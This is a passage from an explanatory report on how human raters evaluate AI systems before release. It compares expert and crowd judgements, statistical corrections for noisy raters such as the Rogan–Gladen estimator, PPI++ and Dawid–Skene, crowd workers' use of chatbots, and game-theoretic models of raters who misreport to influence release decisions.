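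The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report results for the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 crowd workers. For each pair, they used the majority vote of three trained readers or five general readers.

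| Share choosing the AI passage for quality | Trained readers | General readers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, single judgements | about 27% | about 57% | about 30 |
| Prompted models, majority votes | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, single judgements | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, majority votes | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the remaining gap of 6.7 points as not significant. But with only 90 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ±14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. The larger study did find a significant difference after fine-tuning (p < 0.0001). The two results are compatible, but the second study is not an independent replication of the first because both used the same trained readers. The gap clearly narrowed, but there is no good reason to think it disappeared.

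Judging by their written reasons, the two groups seem to have looked for different things. General readers praised passages that flowed well, were organised and were easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence rhythm, and disliked writing that explained too much.

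The same reaction from a rater can count as taste or error depending on how the question is worded. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. That complaint is a matter of taste, shared by plenty of people, if the question is about quality, but it would be wrong if the question were how closely the passage resembled Wallace.

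The researchers asked about resemblance separately, showing readers a passage by the original author. With prompted models, general readers split almost evenly between human and AI, and agreed with one another barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.10). Trained readers favoured the human imitations and agreed much more (0.58). They may well have been better at recognising an author's style. After fine-tuning, though, both groups favoured the AI on resemblance, 74% and 80% of the time, which suggests that general readers can recognise it too when the imitation is close enough.

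Chakrabarty and Dhillon take the experts' higher agreement as a reason to recruit experts to judge writing. But people from a few similar programmes may agree because their teachers trained them to admire the same things, and neither study tests whether their standard is the right one. General readers' agreement may be low because their tastes vary or because some chose carelessly, although the researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons.

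The trained readers also had a conflict of interest, since they were comparing fellow writers' work with AI writing that could compete with it. Blinding limits this only if readers can't guess which passage is the AI's. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted AI passages, and the more detectable a passage was, the less the trained readers liked it. They may have disliked the clichés in these passages, or they may have recognised the passages as AI-written and marked them down. The trained readers later preferred the fine-tuned passages, of which the detector caught only 3%. That preference fits both explanations, but it rules out a simple bias towards whatever their colleagues had written.

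After learning which passages were AI-written, 21 of the writers discussed their choices in interviews. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", which is close to what the general readers said they wanted. Experts don't always apply expert criteria, particularly when they have ten comparisons to complete.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such differences are a matter of taste, with no single standard of good writing behind them. They combined five data sets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then grouped the readers by the features their models relied on.

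Two groups emerged that roughly matched expertise, even though the grouping method had no information about it. Features of sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most for the mainly lay group, while range of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered most for the mainly expert group. Literature students fell into both groups.

Lay readers and experts mostly read different stories in this analysis, which weakens the comparison between them. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and chose the AI's 58% of the time. Critics and professional writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with those of larger models, and chose the AI's 2% of the time. A feature can only affect a reader's choices if it varies among the stories they read, so some of the grouping may reflect the stories rather than the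 readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups judge the same pairs, so their study is better evidence that the readers themselves differ.

### Medicine, law and code

In specialist subjects, people can like an answer that would harm them. Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this for medical advice in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). Physicians sorted AI-written answers to patients' questions into high and low accuracy, and the researchers showed 300 laypeople these answers alongside answers by doctors. The participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the advice.

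This resembles the invented example, in which crowd workers accept 60% of flawed answers. The laypeople were plausibly less accurate than the physicians, because they were rating validity and lacked the knowledge to judge it. But the physicians' labels served as the answer key, so the study can't show how often the physicians were wrong. A fully independent check would compare the advice with later test results or the patient's eventual diagnosis. Such a check matters most where experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

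Evidence from law is less complete. *Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 laypeople. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. This shows which advice persuades clients, but determining whether they chose badly would require either lawyers' ratings of the same advice or records of how similar cases ended.

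Code is easier to check, since anyone can run a program and compare its output with what it should produce. A developer can use such tests to find out how often lay and professional raters accept programs that fail. But programs that pass the same tests may still differ greatly in other ways that professionals care about, such as how hard they are to maintain. An experienced programmer's opinion may be the best available evidence of maintainability.

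Experts and laypeople may also disagree because they judge answers by different criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues asked each group to write the criteria that an AI's answers should meet, both before and after seeing some answers. Experts tended to write specific criteria that drew on knowledge of their subject, while lay users paid more attention to whether an answer was clear and well presented.

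If a developer asks crowd workers and experts for a single "quality" rating, the two groups are therefore likely to rate different things. They will appear to disagree even when both are right about what they rated. Separate questions, like those GDS used for the usefulness and accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, reduce this problem, but they can't correct a crowd worker's mistaken belief that an answer is accurate.

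### When the public is the intended user

If a system is meant to please the public, the developer wants to measure the public's preferences. A novelist's opinion of a bedtime-story generator is at best a prediction of what parents and children will like. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their general readers resemble the people who buy books. They cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages, close to the 57% in their own study. Experts can also misjudge what a layperson will understand, because they fill in missing steps without noticing.

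Crowd workers are not a random sample of the public. The general readers in the larger study all had college degrees, came from the United States or Britain, and had a perfect approval record on Prolific. They also judged short passages, and people who enjoy 450 words of smooth prose may tire of it over a whole book.

People often prefer an answer only because they don't know what is wrong with it. Someone who likes a confident explanation of a tax rule would presumably like it less after learning that the rule had changed. A developer can test for this by showing crowd workers the expert's reason for rejecting an answer and asking them to rate the answer again. Their original disagreement with the expert probably came from a gap in knowledge if they change their minds, and from taste if they understand the objection and still like the answer.

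In the invented example, suppose the crowd workers read the experts' reasons and then accept 20% of flawed answers instead of 60%, while still accepting 90% of sound ones. Their mean acceptance rate falls from 81% to 69%, the pool's falls from 78.7% to 69.1%, and the developer holds the model back. If the reasons don't change the crowd workers' ratings, the pool's rate stays at 78.7%, and the case for release is stronger than the experts' ratings alone indicate.

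Some raters will defer to anything that looks like an expert's opinion, so the test needs a control. As a control, Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among the real ones and counted how often professional translators left them unchanged. The translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, where one rater left 79%. A developer could plant false objections in the same way and subtract the crowd workers' response to them from their response to the real ones.

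### Rater identity and toxicity

The distinction between crowd workers and experts is less clear for toxicity ratings, because the most relevant knowledge may come from a rater's own life. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Nitesh Goyal and colleagues recruited separate pools of raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. They found that identity made a statistically significant difference to how raters judged comments about those groups. Raters in all three pools could be crowd workers, with the same pay and no formal training.

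Ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked raters about their politics and attitudes to race and compared the answers with their toxicity ratings. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

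Those two results need different treatment because one concerns accuracy and the other concerns values. A rater who mistakes a friendly phrase in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult has misunderstood the post, and people who speak the dialect can point out the mistake. But checking the text can't settle how offensive an insult has to be before a system should never produce it. The people whom the insult targets have a strong claim to extra weight on that question, on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy, since they bear most of the harm.

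Averaging can hide the view of a small group of raters. Suppose a tenth of a pool belongs to the group that a chatbot's reply mocks. If 80% of them and 10% of the other raters call the reply toxic, 17% of the whole pool calls it toxic. A release rule that blocks replies at 20% would let it through. A developer who wants to protect the group has to recruit enough of its members to measure their opinion and then apply a separate threshold to it.

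Formal expertise doesn't always make raters stricter, either. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared amateur raters with expert raters, who were feminist and anti-racist activists, and found that the amateurs were more likely to label posts as hate speech. If the same were true for a chatbot's replies, adding experts to the pool would make the system more likely to pass, the reverse of what happens in the invented example. To correct for the mix of raters, a developer therefore has to measure which group is stricter on each kind of question, rather than assume that crowd workers are lenient.

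## Statistical models of noisy raters

A developer who knows how often each group of raters is wrong can adjust the score for those errors, but collecting more ratings does not remove the bias they cause. In the invented example, 70% of the answers are sound, but the average crowd rating approaches 81% as more ratings are collected, because crowd workers accept 60% of the flawed answers.

Majority voting makes this worse. If three crowd workers rate each answer and their errors are independent, the majority accepts 97% of the sound answers and 65% of the flawed ones, or 87.5% of all answers. With more workers per answer, the overall acceptance rate approaches 100%, because each worker is more likely than not to accept even a flawed answer.

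### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose the developer knows that crowd workers accept a share t of sound answers and a share f of flawed ones. If θ is the share of answers that are sound, crowd workers accept p = tθ + f(1 − θ) of all answers. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f) = (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes t is larger than f, meaning that the raters do better than guessing.

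The correction makes the estimates noisier. Dividing by 0.30 multiplies the sampling error by 3.3, so 1,000 crowd ratings with a standard error of 1.2 points give a corrected estimate with a standard error of 4.1 points. For experts the divisor is 0.85, and the standard error of 1,000 ratings rises only from 1.5 points to 1.7. It therefore takes nearly six crowd ratings to match the precision of one expert rating, so using crowd workers saves money on this task only if a crowd rating costs less than about a sixth as much as an expert rating.

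### Estimating error rates from a subsample

In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates, usually by having experts rate a random subsample, called the calibration set, and counting how often crowd workers accept the answers that experts accept and reject. This treats the experts as the truth, so it can at best recover the experts' acceptance rate, which is 69.5% in the example. Crowd workers accept 89% of the answers that experts accept and 63% of those that experts reject. The gap between the two rates is now 25 points instead of 30, and the correction multiplies errors by about four.

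Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the two rates. The developer takes the crowd's average on the large set and subtracts the average difference between crowd and expert ratings on the calibration set, which here gives 81 − 11.5 = 69.5%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much the crowd ratings should count:

estimate = expert average on the calibration set + λ × (crowd average on the large set − crowd average on the calibration set)

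PPI++ is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the crowd when λ = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimator and proves that, in large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It also proves that, for yes-or-no ratings, no well-behaved estimator beats PPI++ with the best choice of λ.

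Their formulas show what each method would achieve in the invented example. Suppose one crowd worker rates each of 1,000 answers, and a crowd worker and an expert both rate another 200.

| Estimate | Centred on | Standard error (points) | Chance of passing the 75% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd average, uncorrected | 81.0% | 1.2 | almost certain |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 69.5% | 11.6 | 32% |
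| PPI | 69.5% | 3.8 | 7% |
| The 200 expert ratings alone | 69.5% | 3.3 | 5% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.29) | 69.5% | 3.1 | 4% |

The 1,000 crowd ratings contribute almost nothing. With PPI++ they improve the estimate about as much as 16 extra expert ratings would, and with ordinary PPI they make it worse. Even collecting one crowd rating on each of an unlimited number of answers would reduce the variance by only 9%, because a single crowd rating correlates at 0.3 with an expert's.

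Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with two language models as the noisy raters and the human votes as the truth. They used a tenth of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 per comparison. In some cases, none of the uncorrected 90% intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide and so gave almost no information. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, which Chen and colleagues present as a success. PPI++ did succeed compared with the other corrections, but an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 25 points wide, so the AI judges seem to have added little or nothing.

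The correction works better with accurate raters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of points made by different reviewers. The model recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones, so the correction multiplied the error by only 1.2. The paper then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including some where both reviewers were human, although none of the labelled pairs were of this kind. It calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

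Small calibration sets are a common weakness. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting an automatic rater reduced the measured difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, overshooting the 7.0 points measured by the study's primary rater. Such an overshoot is unsurprising with only 48 calibration items per condition.

A developer who tests successive versions of a system will want to reuse the raters' error rates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the raters make errors at the same rates on every system, whereas PPI++ needs new calibration ratings for each system. Equal error rates are a strong assumption. Suppose that a new version of the invented model is still right 70% of the time but writes more persuasively, so that crowd workers accept 80% of its flawed answers.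 Their acceptance rate rises to 87%, and the correction with the old error rates gives (0.87 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 90%. The developer would report a 20-point rise in quality even though the model was no more accurate.

### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. Their model gives each item a hidden true state and each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each true state. It assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true state is fixed. Raters who tend to agree with the emerging consensus count for more, which in turn shifts the consensus.

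For accept-or-reject ratings, the estimation goes as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional verdict on each item.
2. From these verdicts, calculate the share of sound items, and how often each rater accepts sound items and flawed ones.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is sound.
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities in place of the verdicts, so that an item with a 30% chance of being sound counts as 0.3 of a sound item and 0.7 of a flawed one.
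5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the fit to the ratings stops improving.

This is an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Step 3 is Bayes' rule:

P(sound) = μS / (μS + (1 − μ)F)

Here μ is the share of sound items, S is the probability of the observed ratings if the item is sound, and F is their probability if it is flawed. Independence lets the developer calculate S and F by multiplying the raters' individual probabilities.

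Suppose that three crowd workers in the invented example accept an answer and one expert rejects it. If the answer is sound, the chance of these ratings is 0.90³ × 0.05, or 0.036. If it is flawed, the chance is 0.60³ × 0.90, or 0.194. With 70% of all answers sound,

P(sound) = 0.70 × 0.036 / (0.70 × 0.036 + 0.30 × 0.194) = 0.30

The answer is probably flawed, even though three crowd workers accept it and only the expert rejects it. Each crowd worker's acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is sound by 1.5, while the expert's rejection divides them by 18. Six crowd workers would have to accept the answer to outweigh the expert.

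The method needs several raters to rate the same items. With only two raters and no answer key, many combinations of error rates fit the ratings equally well, so the result depends on the starting values and any prior assumptions.

### When raters share their errors

Three crowd workers who accept an answer for the same bad reason provide one piece of evidence. If they effectively make a single common judgement, the calculation uses 0.90 and 0.60 once each instead of three times, and the probability that the answer is sound falls from 30% to 16%. The gap grows with the size of the crowd. If eight crowd workers accept and one expert rejects, the probability is 77% under the independent model but still 16% if the crowd workers make one common judgement.

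Shared errors can also distort the estimated error rates. In the earlier variant of the example, 60% of the flawed answers fool every crowd worker and the other 40% fool none. The crowd's ratings then split the answers into two obvious groups, the 88% that nearly all crowd workers accept and the 12% that all of them reject. Given enough ratings from the eight crowd workers and two experts, Dawid–Skene would classify the first group as sound. It would estimate the model's quality at 88%, which is further from the truth than the plain average of 81%. It would also rate the experts as less accurate than the crowd workers, because experts accept only 78% of the first group and crowd workers accept 92%. To prevent this, the developer has to supply some outside verdicts, for example by including items whose true state is known.

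Crowd workers can share errors because the same answers mislead them all or because they ask the same chatbot. If two of the three crowd workers in the worked item had copied their verdicts from one chatbot, and it made errors at the same rate as they do, the probability that the answer is sound would be 23%. If that chatbot were also the system under test, its verdicts would influence the decision on its own release.

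There is good evidence that crowd workers use language models for written tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and 14 of the 44 gave high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. These are the researchers' impressions, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Workers' own accounts roughly agree. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 people on Prolific in which nearly a third said they had used language models for some survey work, and under 10% said they did so very frequently.

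Fully automated participants appear to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which chatbots seemed to have produced 16% of the data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform, with little cause for concern on the other platforms. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes what may be the same study. His company recruited 5,200 participants across ten platforms and detected AI agents in 1% or less of the responses outside Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an obvious interest in that result. A test for automated agents may also miss people who read the question, ask a chatbot and enter its answer themselves.

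Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and ratings could be different. Clicking "accept" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so a worker has less to gain from using a chatbot, but checking a difficult answer properly can take a long time. A planned experiment in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) should help, since it would give about 3,000 online workers tasks that include data labelling and vary their pay.

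Copied ratings are also harder to detect than copied text, because a rating has no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that uses only the ratings. The developer has a popular chatbot rate the same items, groups the items by the chatbot's rating, and measures how much the human raters still agree within each group. Within a group, workers who copied the chatbot should agree with others little more than by chance, while workers who judged the items themselves should still agree. In two data sets of subjective labels, human ratings kept more of their agreement than ratings from a second run of the same chatbot. But the chatbot's ratings usually kept some too, and the method works only if the developer chooses a chatbot similar to the one the workers used. Zhang and colleagues conclude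 that the check can catch workers who copy or guess on some items, but that it would be much harder to catch workers who combine their own judgement with the chatbot's in more complex ways.

### Expected credit and stable rankings

Dawid–Skene is often used to produce a single verdict per item, which discards information that a developer could use. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, keep the probabilities. They fit almost the same model, with prior assumptions that stop the estimates from becoming extreme, and give each item its expected credit:

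credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

A system's score is the average credit of its items. The worked item above, with three acceptances and one expert rejection, gets a credit of 1 under majority vote, 0 under Dawid–Skene with a single verdict, and 0.30 under this method. System scores can also differ widely between methods when raters are weak. If three crowd workers rate each answer in the invented example, the model scores 87.5% under both majority vote and single verdicts, while the average expected credit is 70% if the error rates are right and the errors are independent.

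Bonagiri and colleagues mainly want a ranking of systems that doesn't depend on which raters happened to take part. To measure this, they rank the systems using all the raters, then using a random subset, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The average over many subsets is the method's ranking stability. A method that ignored the ratings and ranked systems alphabetically would score 1, so stability is only useful alongside some evidence of accuracy.

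In simulations where the truth was known and up to 40% of the raters were adversarial, plain Dawid–Skene estimated systems' scores more accurately than majority vote or expected credit in every setting. With no adversaries, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a system's score was 3.7 points out of 100 for Dawid–Skene and 4.5 for the other two methods. With 40% adversaries, it was 5.9 for Dawid–Skene, 7.4 for expected credit and 9.2 for majority vote. Adversaries did far less damage to the rankings, and even majority vote still got 98.8% of them right. The larger effect on scores matters to a developer whose release rule compares a score with a fixed bar.

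Bonagiri and colleagues also write that expected credit consistently had smaller errors than majority vote, but their table has exceptions. With three ratings per item, a common number in practice, the typical error was 7.6 points for expected credit and 6.9 for majority vote.

The results on real ratings were mixed. The figures below are the average standard deviation of a system's rank when Bonagiri and colleagues removed raters at random, so lower values mean more stable rankings.

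| Data set | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit helped on one data set, made no difference on two and did slightly worse on the fourth. The two ties are weak evidence, because each involves only two systems with clearly different scores. MSLR had only 39 summaries and two raters, too few to estimate error rates reliably.

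On MT-Bench, the choice of method changed the models' scores but not their ranking. The model Vicuna-13B came fourth under all three methods, but it scored 0.478 by majority vote and 0.622 by expected credit. With a release threshold of 0.5, it would be held back under majority vote and released under expected credit. How the researchers counted ties had an even larger effect, moving Vicuna-13B's expected credit between 0.441 and 0.706.

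An earlier, stricter measure is stable ranking probability, from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). It is the chance that, if a whole evaluation were repeated with the same design, every statistically significant difference in the first evaluation would point the same way in the second. One reversal among dozens of significant differences counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues chose such a strict measure because averages of Kendall's tau mostly reflect pairs of systems that any evaluation could tell apart. In the STABLEVAL simulations, for example, Kendall's tau between majority vote's ranking and the true ranking stayed between 0.977 and 0.997 however many adversaries there were, even as the error in majority vote's scores doubled.

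Riley and colleagues used the measure to compare designs by resampling nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators. They strongly recommend that the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, so that differences in strictness cancel out. They also recommend equal workloads and, on a fixed budget, a single rating per item. A single rating per item conflicts with Dawid–Skene, which can't estimate error rates unless raters judge some of the same items. They recommend less strongly that each rater's scores be rescaled to the same mean and spread. Rescaling suits ranking systems but not comparing them with a fixed threshold, because it removes the absolute level of the scores.

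### Sending selected items to better raters

A developer can send doubtful items to a better rater instead of correcting crowd ratings afterwards. Jain and colleagues tested this with an AI rater and crowd workers. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with its majority answer. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd's majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those 280 to the crowd raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

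Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same data, so a fresh set would probably show a slightly smaller gain. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the crowd workers could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. That help stopped working as the raters gained practice. The less accurate group added value because its errors fell on different items. Similarly, a design that sends items from crowd workers to experts depends on the crowd's ratings showing which items need an expert.

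In the invented example, suppose three crowd workers rate each answer and an expert decides every answer they don't unanimously accept. If the crowd's errors are independent, experts see 42% of the answers, and the share of correct verdicts rises from 79% under majority vote to 90%. Experts rating every answer would be correct on 93.5%. But the final acceptance rate is 77.9%, and the developer still releases the model, because nobody checks the flawed answers that all three crowd workers accepted.

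Shared errors remove even the gain in accuracy. In the variant with persuasive flawed answers, those answers never reach an expert, so the design is right 80% of the time, the same as majority vote, even though experts rate 31% of the answers.

The remedy is to give experts a random sample of the unanimous acceptances as well. In this last case, the experts would reject about 27 in 100 of those items, compared with 15 if the crowd's errors were independent, so the sample also tests for shared errors. Weighting the experts' verdicts in each group by the group's size recovers their overall acceptance rate of 69.5%. Expert ratings of the disputed items alone can't serve as a calibration set, because PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction both assume that the items the experts saw were chosen at random.

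### When raters respond to the release rule

All of these methods assume that a rater's error rates are fixed. They handle some bad raters well. For example, a rater who accepts everything is equally likely to accept a sound answer and a flawed one, so Dawid–Skene gives their ratings no weight once it has enough of them.

Statistical models of noisy raters work badly when raters change their behaviour because the decision is at stake. Suppose the developer measures the crowd workers' error rates in a trial run, and a tenth of the workers then accept everything in the real evaluation because they want the AI system released. The crowd's acceptance rate rises only from 81% to 82.9%. The correction, still using the old error rates, gives (0.829 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 76.3%, so a system that should have failed at 70% passes the 75% bar. Dividing by 0.30 multiplies deliberate bias by 3.3, just as it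 multiplies noise.

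## Theory of raters who want to influence the decision

Raters who care about the release decision can choose their ratings to shift the combined score. In the invented example, the eight crowd workers and two experts have a mean acceptance rate of 78.7%, so the developer releases the model. If one expert wants to stop the release and rejects every answer, the mean falls to 71.75% and the developer holds the model back.

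A much less obvious lie would also work, because any acceptance rate below 32.5% from this expert brings the mean under the 75% bar. The expert could still accept almost half of the answers they honestly consider good enough. Dawid–Skene would give no weight to someone who rejects everything, but selective rejection is harder to detect. When the mean is already near the bar, even a tiny lie is enough. For example, a pool of six experts and four crowd workers has a mean of 74.1%, and one rater who wants the launch can raise it to 75% by accepting nine more answers in every hundred.

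If the developer wants to release only models with at least 75% sound answers, the expert's lie leads to the right decision here, since only 70% are sound, but the developer can't tell this from the ratings. With honest raters, a model passes if at least 61% of its answers are sound. When one expert rejects everything, it needs at least 80%. The lie therefore blocks models between 61% and 75%, which should fail, and also models between 75% and 80%, which should pass.

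The developer could use the median of the ten acceptance rates instead of the mean. The median is 81% whether or not the expert lies, because eight of the raters have that rate. But 81% is the crowd workers' inflated rate, and the median would stay there even if both experts were honest.

### What a biased rater can credibly report

A developer who knows that a rater has a stake in the decision will discount the rater's report, and the rater, expecting this, will exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this process ends. In their model, an informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call the report "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it.

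Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, gives the simplest version. Applied to AI, it has one rater who knows the system's quality, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't know θ and chooses a, the share of users who get the system. The developer wants a to equal θ, and the rater wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the rater's bias towards release. Each loses the square of the distance from their ideal:

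developer's payoff = −(θ − a)²

rater's payoff = −(θ + b − a)²

If the developer believed every report, the rater would gain by reporting θ + b instead of θ, so complete honesty can't last. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, the rater reveals only which of several intervals contains θ, and the developer chooses the midpoint of that interval.

To find the boundaries between intervals, consider a rater who sees a quality exactly on the boundary θ_n. This rater must be indifferent between the reports on either side, so their ideal action, θ_n + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that

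θ_(n+1) − θ_n = (θ_n − θ_(n−1)) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At a bias of 1/20, at most three intervals fit, with boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only one fits, so the report contains no information. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases, with the developer's root-mean-square error.

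| Bias | What the rater can credibly report | Developer's typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the exact quality | 0 |
| 0.05 | below 13%, 13% to 47%, or above 47% | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | below or above 30% | 17.6 |
| 0.20 | below or above 10% | 24.7 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 28.9 |

A rater who favours release is more believable when reporting bad news, so the lower intervals are narrower. At a bias of only 0.05, the top interval runs from 47% to 100%, so the developer can't tell a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 90%. Both the rater and the developer would be better off if the rater could make a binding promise to be honest.

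The developer can also get better results by committing to a decision rule in advance. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk assumes a receiver who can't make such a commitment, and that commitment makes more outcomes possible. With a bias of 0.05, a developer who promised to do whatever the rater recommended would never be off by more than 5 points, compared with a typical error of 12.6 points without the promise. A published release rule is a commitment of this general kind. GDS's decision on GOV.UK Chat was closer to cheap talk, because people looked at several numbers and then made up their minds.

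A decision only between releasing and not releasing needs less information. Suppose the developer wants to release a system if at least 75% of its answers are sound, while the rater would accept 70%. Suppose also that the developer's gain or loss from a release is proportional to the distance from 75%. The rater recommends every system at 70% or above. These systems average 85%, so the developer does best to follow the recommendation, and the rater's standard replaces the developer's. If the rater would accept less than 50%, the recommended systems average less than 75%, and the developer does better to ignore the advice.

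In this model, a rater who wants the same decision whatever the system's quality can't convey any information. This may be true of a worker who is certain the system will take their job, or a tester whose bonus depends on the launch.

The same tester may still be credible about which of two versions is better. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off too. This supports asking interested raters to compare versions rather than score them. The argument is fragile, because a tester who even slightly favours one version has a reason to recommend it regardless of quality, and Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are.

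With two informed raters, the developer could in principle learn the whole truth by threatening to do something they both dislike if their reports differ, because neither would gain by lying if the other told the truth. This works only if both raters know the quality exactly. In the invented example, an honest crowd worker and an honest expert disagree about 27% of answers, so the developer would often have to carry out the threat even when both were honest.

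These results also assume that the developer knows how biased the rater is, which is rarely true, and that lying has no downside for the rater. But many people dislike lying and will report honestly even against their own interest. The model describes the least a developer can count on learning from raters, and real raters may well reveal more.

### Decisive votes and expert vetoes

Raters can have reason to misreport even if all of them want the right decision. In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks found that voters with a shared goal often have reason not to vote according to their own information. A vote affects the result only when the other votes don't already settle it. A voter who wants the best result should therefore vote as if the others haven't settled it, and take into account what that implies about the others' information.

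For example, suppose a developer releases a system only if all five experts approve, so each expert has a veto. Each expert forms an opinion on whether the system is fit for release, and each opinion is right 80% of the time. Half of all systems are fit, and the experts consider releasing an unfit system and blocking a fit one equally harmful.

An expert with an unfavourable opinion can change the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four vote honestly, there are four favourable opinions against one, which makes the odds 64 to 1 that the system is fit, so the doubtful expert should approve it.

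The other experts can reason in the same way, and if everyone always approved, the approvals would be worthless as evidence. In the equilibrium where all five use the same strategy and their votes still carry some information, an expert with an unfavourable opinion approves about 56% of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that unanimity can cause many errors of both kinds, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury. The same calculation for panels of experts gives these shares of unfit systems released:

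| Experts | Veto, honest votes | Veto, strategic votes | Majority, honest votes |
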